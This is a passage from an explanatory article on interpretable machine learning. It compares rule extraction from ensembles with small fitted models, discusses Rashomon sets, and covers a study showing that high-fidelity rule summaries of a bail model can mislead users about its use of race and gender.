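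Boosting can also learn a short weighted sum of rules without a large ensemble. *Interpretable Representation Learning for Additive Rule Ensembles* (Behzadimanesh, Le Bodic and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. For each training case, the algorithm calculates how strongly the current prediction should change and in which direction. It then builds a rule one condition at a time, looking for a group of cases that need a large total change in the same direction. After adding the rule, it refits the weights of all the rules.

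They extend this by allowing conditions on weighted sums of features. In a banknote example, one such condition replaced two ordinary rules that had four conditions in total. On all ten of their datasets, the new method reached the same error as ordinary rule boosting with less complexity, even when every feature in a weighted sum counted toward complexity. For wine quality, the median complexity fell from 43 to 9. But conditions on weighted sums are harder to interpret, as are multivariate splits in trees. The experiments used at most 500 training cases and didn't compare the rules with large ensembles.

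### How close small models come to ensembles

For classification, small models are often nearly as accurate as ensembles. The plain decision tree in Obregon's 2026 benchmark came within about 0.03 of the ensembles in macro-F1. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 pharmaceutical classification tasks in which readable models were only slightly less accurate than ensembles. It also describes a study of public policy problems that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. That study also found that readable models were not generally more explainable, which counts against Rudin's side.

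On small datasets, prior knowledge may make up for a lack of data. Yakushev, Shutova and Rubachev (2025), in *Talking Trees*, gave a language model tools for building and checking decision trees. The model's single trees outperformed those built by the standard greedy algorithm and were competitive with tree ensembles.

The gap seems larger in regression, as in the household-income survey, probably because a tree with a few leaves can predict only a few different values. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression did best on regression. The first adds up a separate curve for each feature and the second searches for a formula, so the best readable model for predicting a number may not consist of rules.

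Liu and colleagues made the most direct comparison between extracting rules and fitting a small model, limiting all methods to between 5 and 30 rules. Their extracted rules consistently had a higher R² on new data than FIGS, a small version of BART, and single trees trained to imitate the ensemble. However, they were testing their own method, and weighted sums of rules are more flexible than single trees of the same size.

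Even so, the comparison suggests that the ensemble was useful mainly as a source of good candidate rules. The imitating trees learned from the ensemble's predictions and still performed worse, whereas Liu and colleagues fitted the weights of their rules to the true outcomes.

### Many models fit equally well

Leo Breiman called the existence of many different, equally accurate models the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. A Rashomon set contains every model of a given kind whose loss is within a chosen margin ε of the lowest. For sparse trees, the loss is the error rate plus the penalty for leaves.

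Limited data make such sets large. Suppose two trees disagree on 55 of 1,000 test cases, and the first is right on 30 of those and the second on 25. Their error rates differ by half a percentage point, but if the trees were equally good, the first would still be right on at least 30 of the 55 about 30% of the time. Correlated features, such as height and surface area in the heating-load rules, add more alternatives.

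Babbar and colleagues counted the trees of depth up to 5 that were within one percentage point of optimal, and found at least 850 for the spam data and 528 for a credit dataset. Rudin argues from this abundance that readable models should often exist, since a large and varied set of accurate models probably contains a simple one. But this is a conjecture, and the set may be hard to search.

The same abundance makes it risky to read a rule as a fact about the data. A rule that tests height doesn't show that height matters more than surface area, or that a model without height would predict worse. SIRUS and approximation trees are designed to produce the same rules on every run, but equally good alternatives may still exist.

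One answer is to measure how much each feature matters across the whole set instead of in one model. On the bicycle data, the full calculation took about four hours, while Babbar and colleagues' approximation gave almost identical results in about three minutes. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) lists the trees from best to worst, so users can stop once they have seen enough.

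The thresholds still limit what these methods can find. *ArborEnum* (2026) shows that a coarse set of thresholds can leave out many good trees, some important features and some conflicting predictions. Thresholds from an ensemble may have the same effect, since they all come from one model.

### Accurate imitations that mislead

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether a faithful-looking simplification can mislead people about which features a model uses. Their data covered about 32,000 defendants released on bail, with 37 features. They first asked 47 law students which features a bail model should use. The students objected most to race and gender, and the features they most wanted included were past time in jail and past failures to appear in court.

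Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the other two features. It was a readable set of rules, so they could show it directly to some participants. They also built three simplified versions, choosing which features could appear. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one of the simplified versions and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

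| What participants saw | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | yes | no | 100% | 9.1% |
| Version 1 | no | no | 97.3% | 70% |
| Version 2 | yes | yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Version 3 | no | yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between one in ten and seven or more in ten is unlikely to be due to chance. The students trusted the model when they couldn't see race and gender, even though the instructions warned that the rules showed only correlations.

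A high fidelity score doesn't show that a simplification uses the same features as the original model. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the population, a model that tests x₂ ≥ 0 and a simplification that tests x₁ ≥ 0 agree on every case, so fidelity is 100% even though they use different features. In the bail data, other features together could stand in for race and gender.

Lakkaraju and Bastani deliberately designed the misleading versions, so their experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary methods mislead people. But ordinary methods also choose between correlated features, often because of tiny differences in fit. ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS may be an example of the opposite error, where the simplified model includes a feature the original doesn't use.

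Letting people ask questions seems to help. In a follow-up, six students could explore how the model treated defendants of different races or genders, and only one trusted it. An auditor of a tree ensemble can go further and list every feature used in its splits. A feature not on the list has no direct effect on the output, although correlated features can carry the same information. The auditor can also change only the race in each record and count how many predictions change.

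Rudin suggests calling such simplified models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. This term is more accurate for a rule list with high fidelity, because fidelity measures only how closely the list's outputs agree with the forest's.

### When each choice is better supported

Simplifying is the better choice for examining an ensemble that is already used to make decisions. The rules should be fitted to the ensemble's predictions, and the test inputs should include cases that break the usual correlations between features.

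If no model is in use yet and the task is classification with a modest number of meaningful features, the evidence favours fitting a small model first. An ensemble is still worth training for comparison, but there is little reason to deploy it if the small model's accuracy is within a percentage point or so of the ensemble's. Rudin proposes a similar rule for organisations, which would have to report the accuracy of readable methods whenever they introduce a black box.

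For regression, or when there are hundreds of features, Liu and colleagues' results favour training an ensemble, extracting rules and refitting their weights to the true outcomes. If the rules then replace the ensemble, Rudin's objection about fidelity no longer applies, because the rules themselves make the decisions. Their accuracy on new data still needs testing.

If every model small enough to read loses too much accuracy, it is reasonable to keep the ensemble and summarize it with a rule list, reporting the list's fidelity to the ensemble separately for each class.

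To learn which features matter in the world, it is safer to look for those that nearly all the good models need than to rely on a single small model, whether extracted from a forest or fitted directly.
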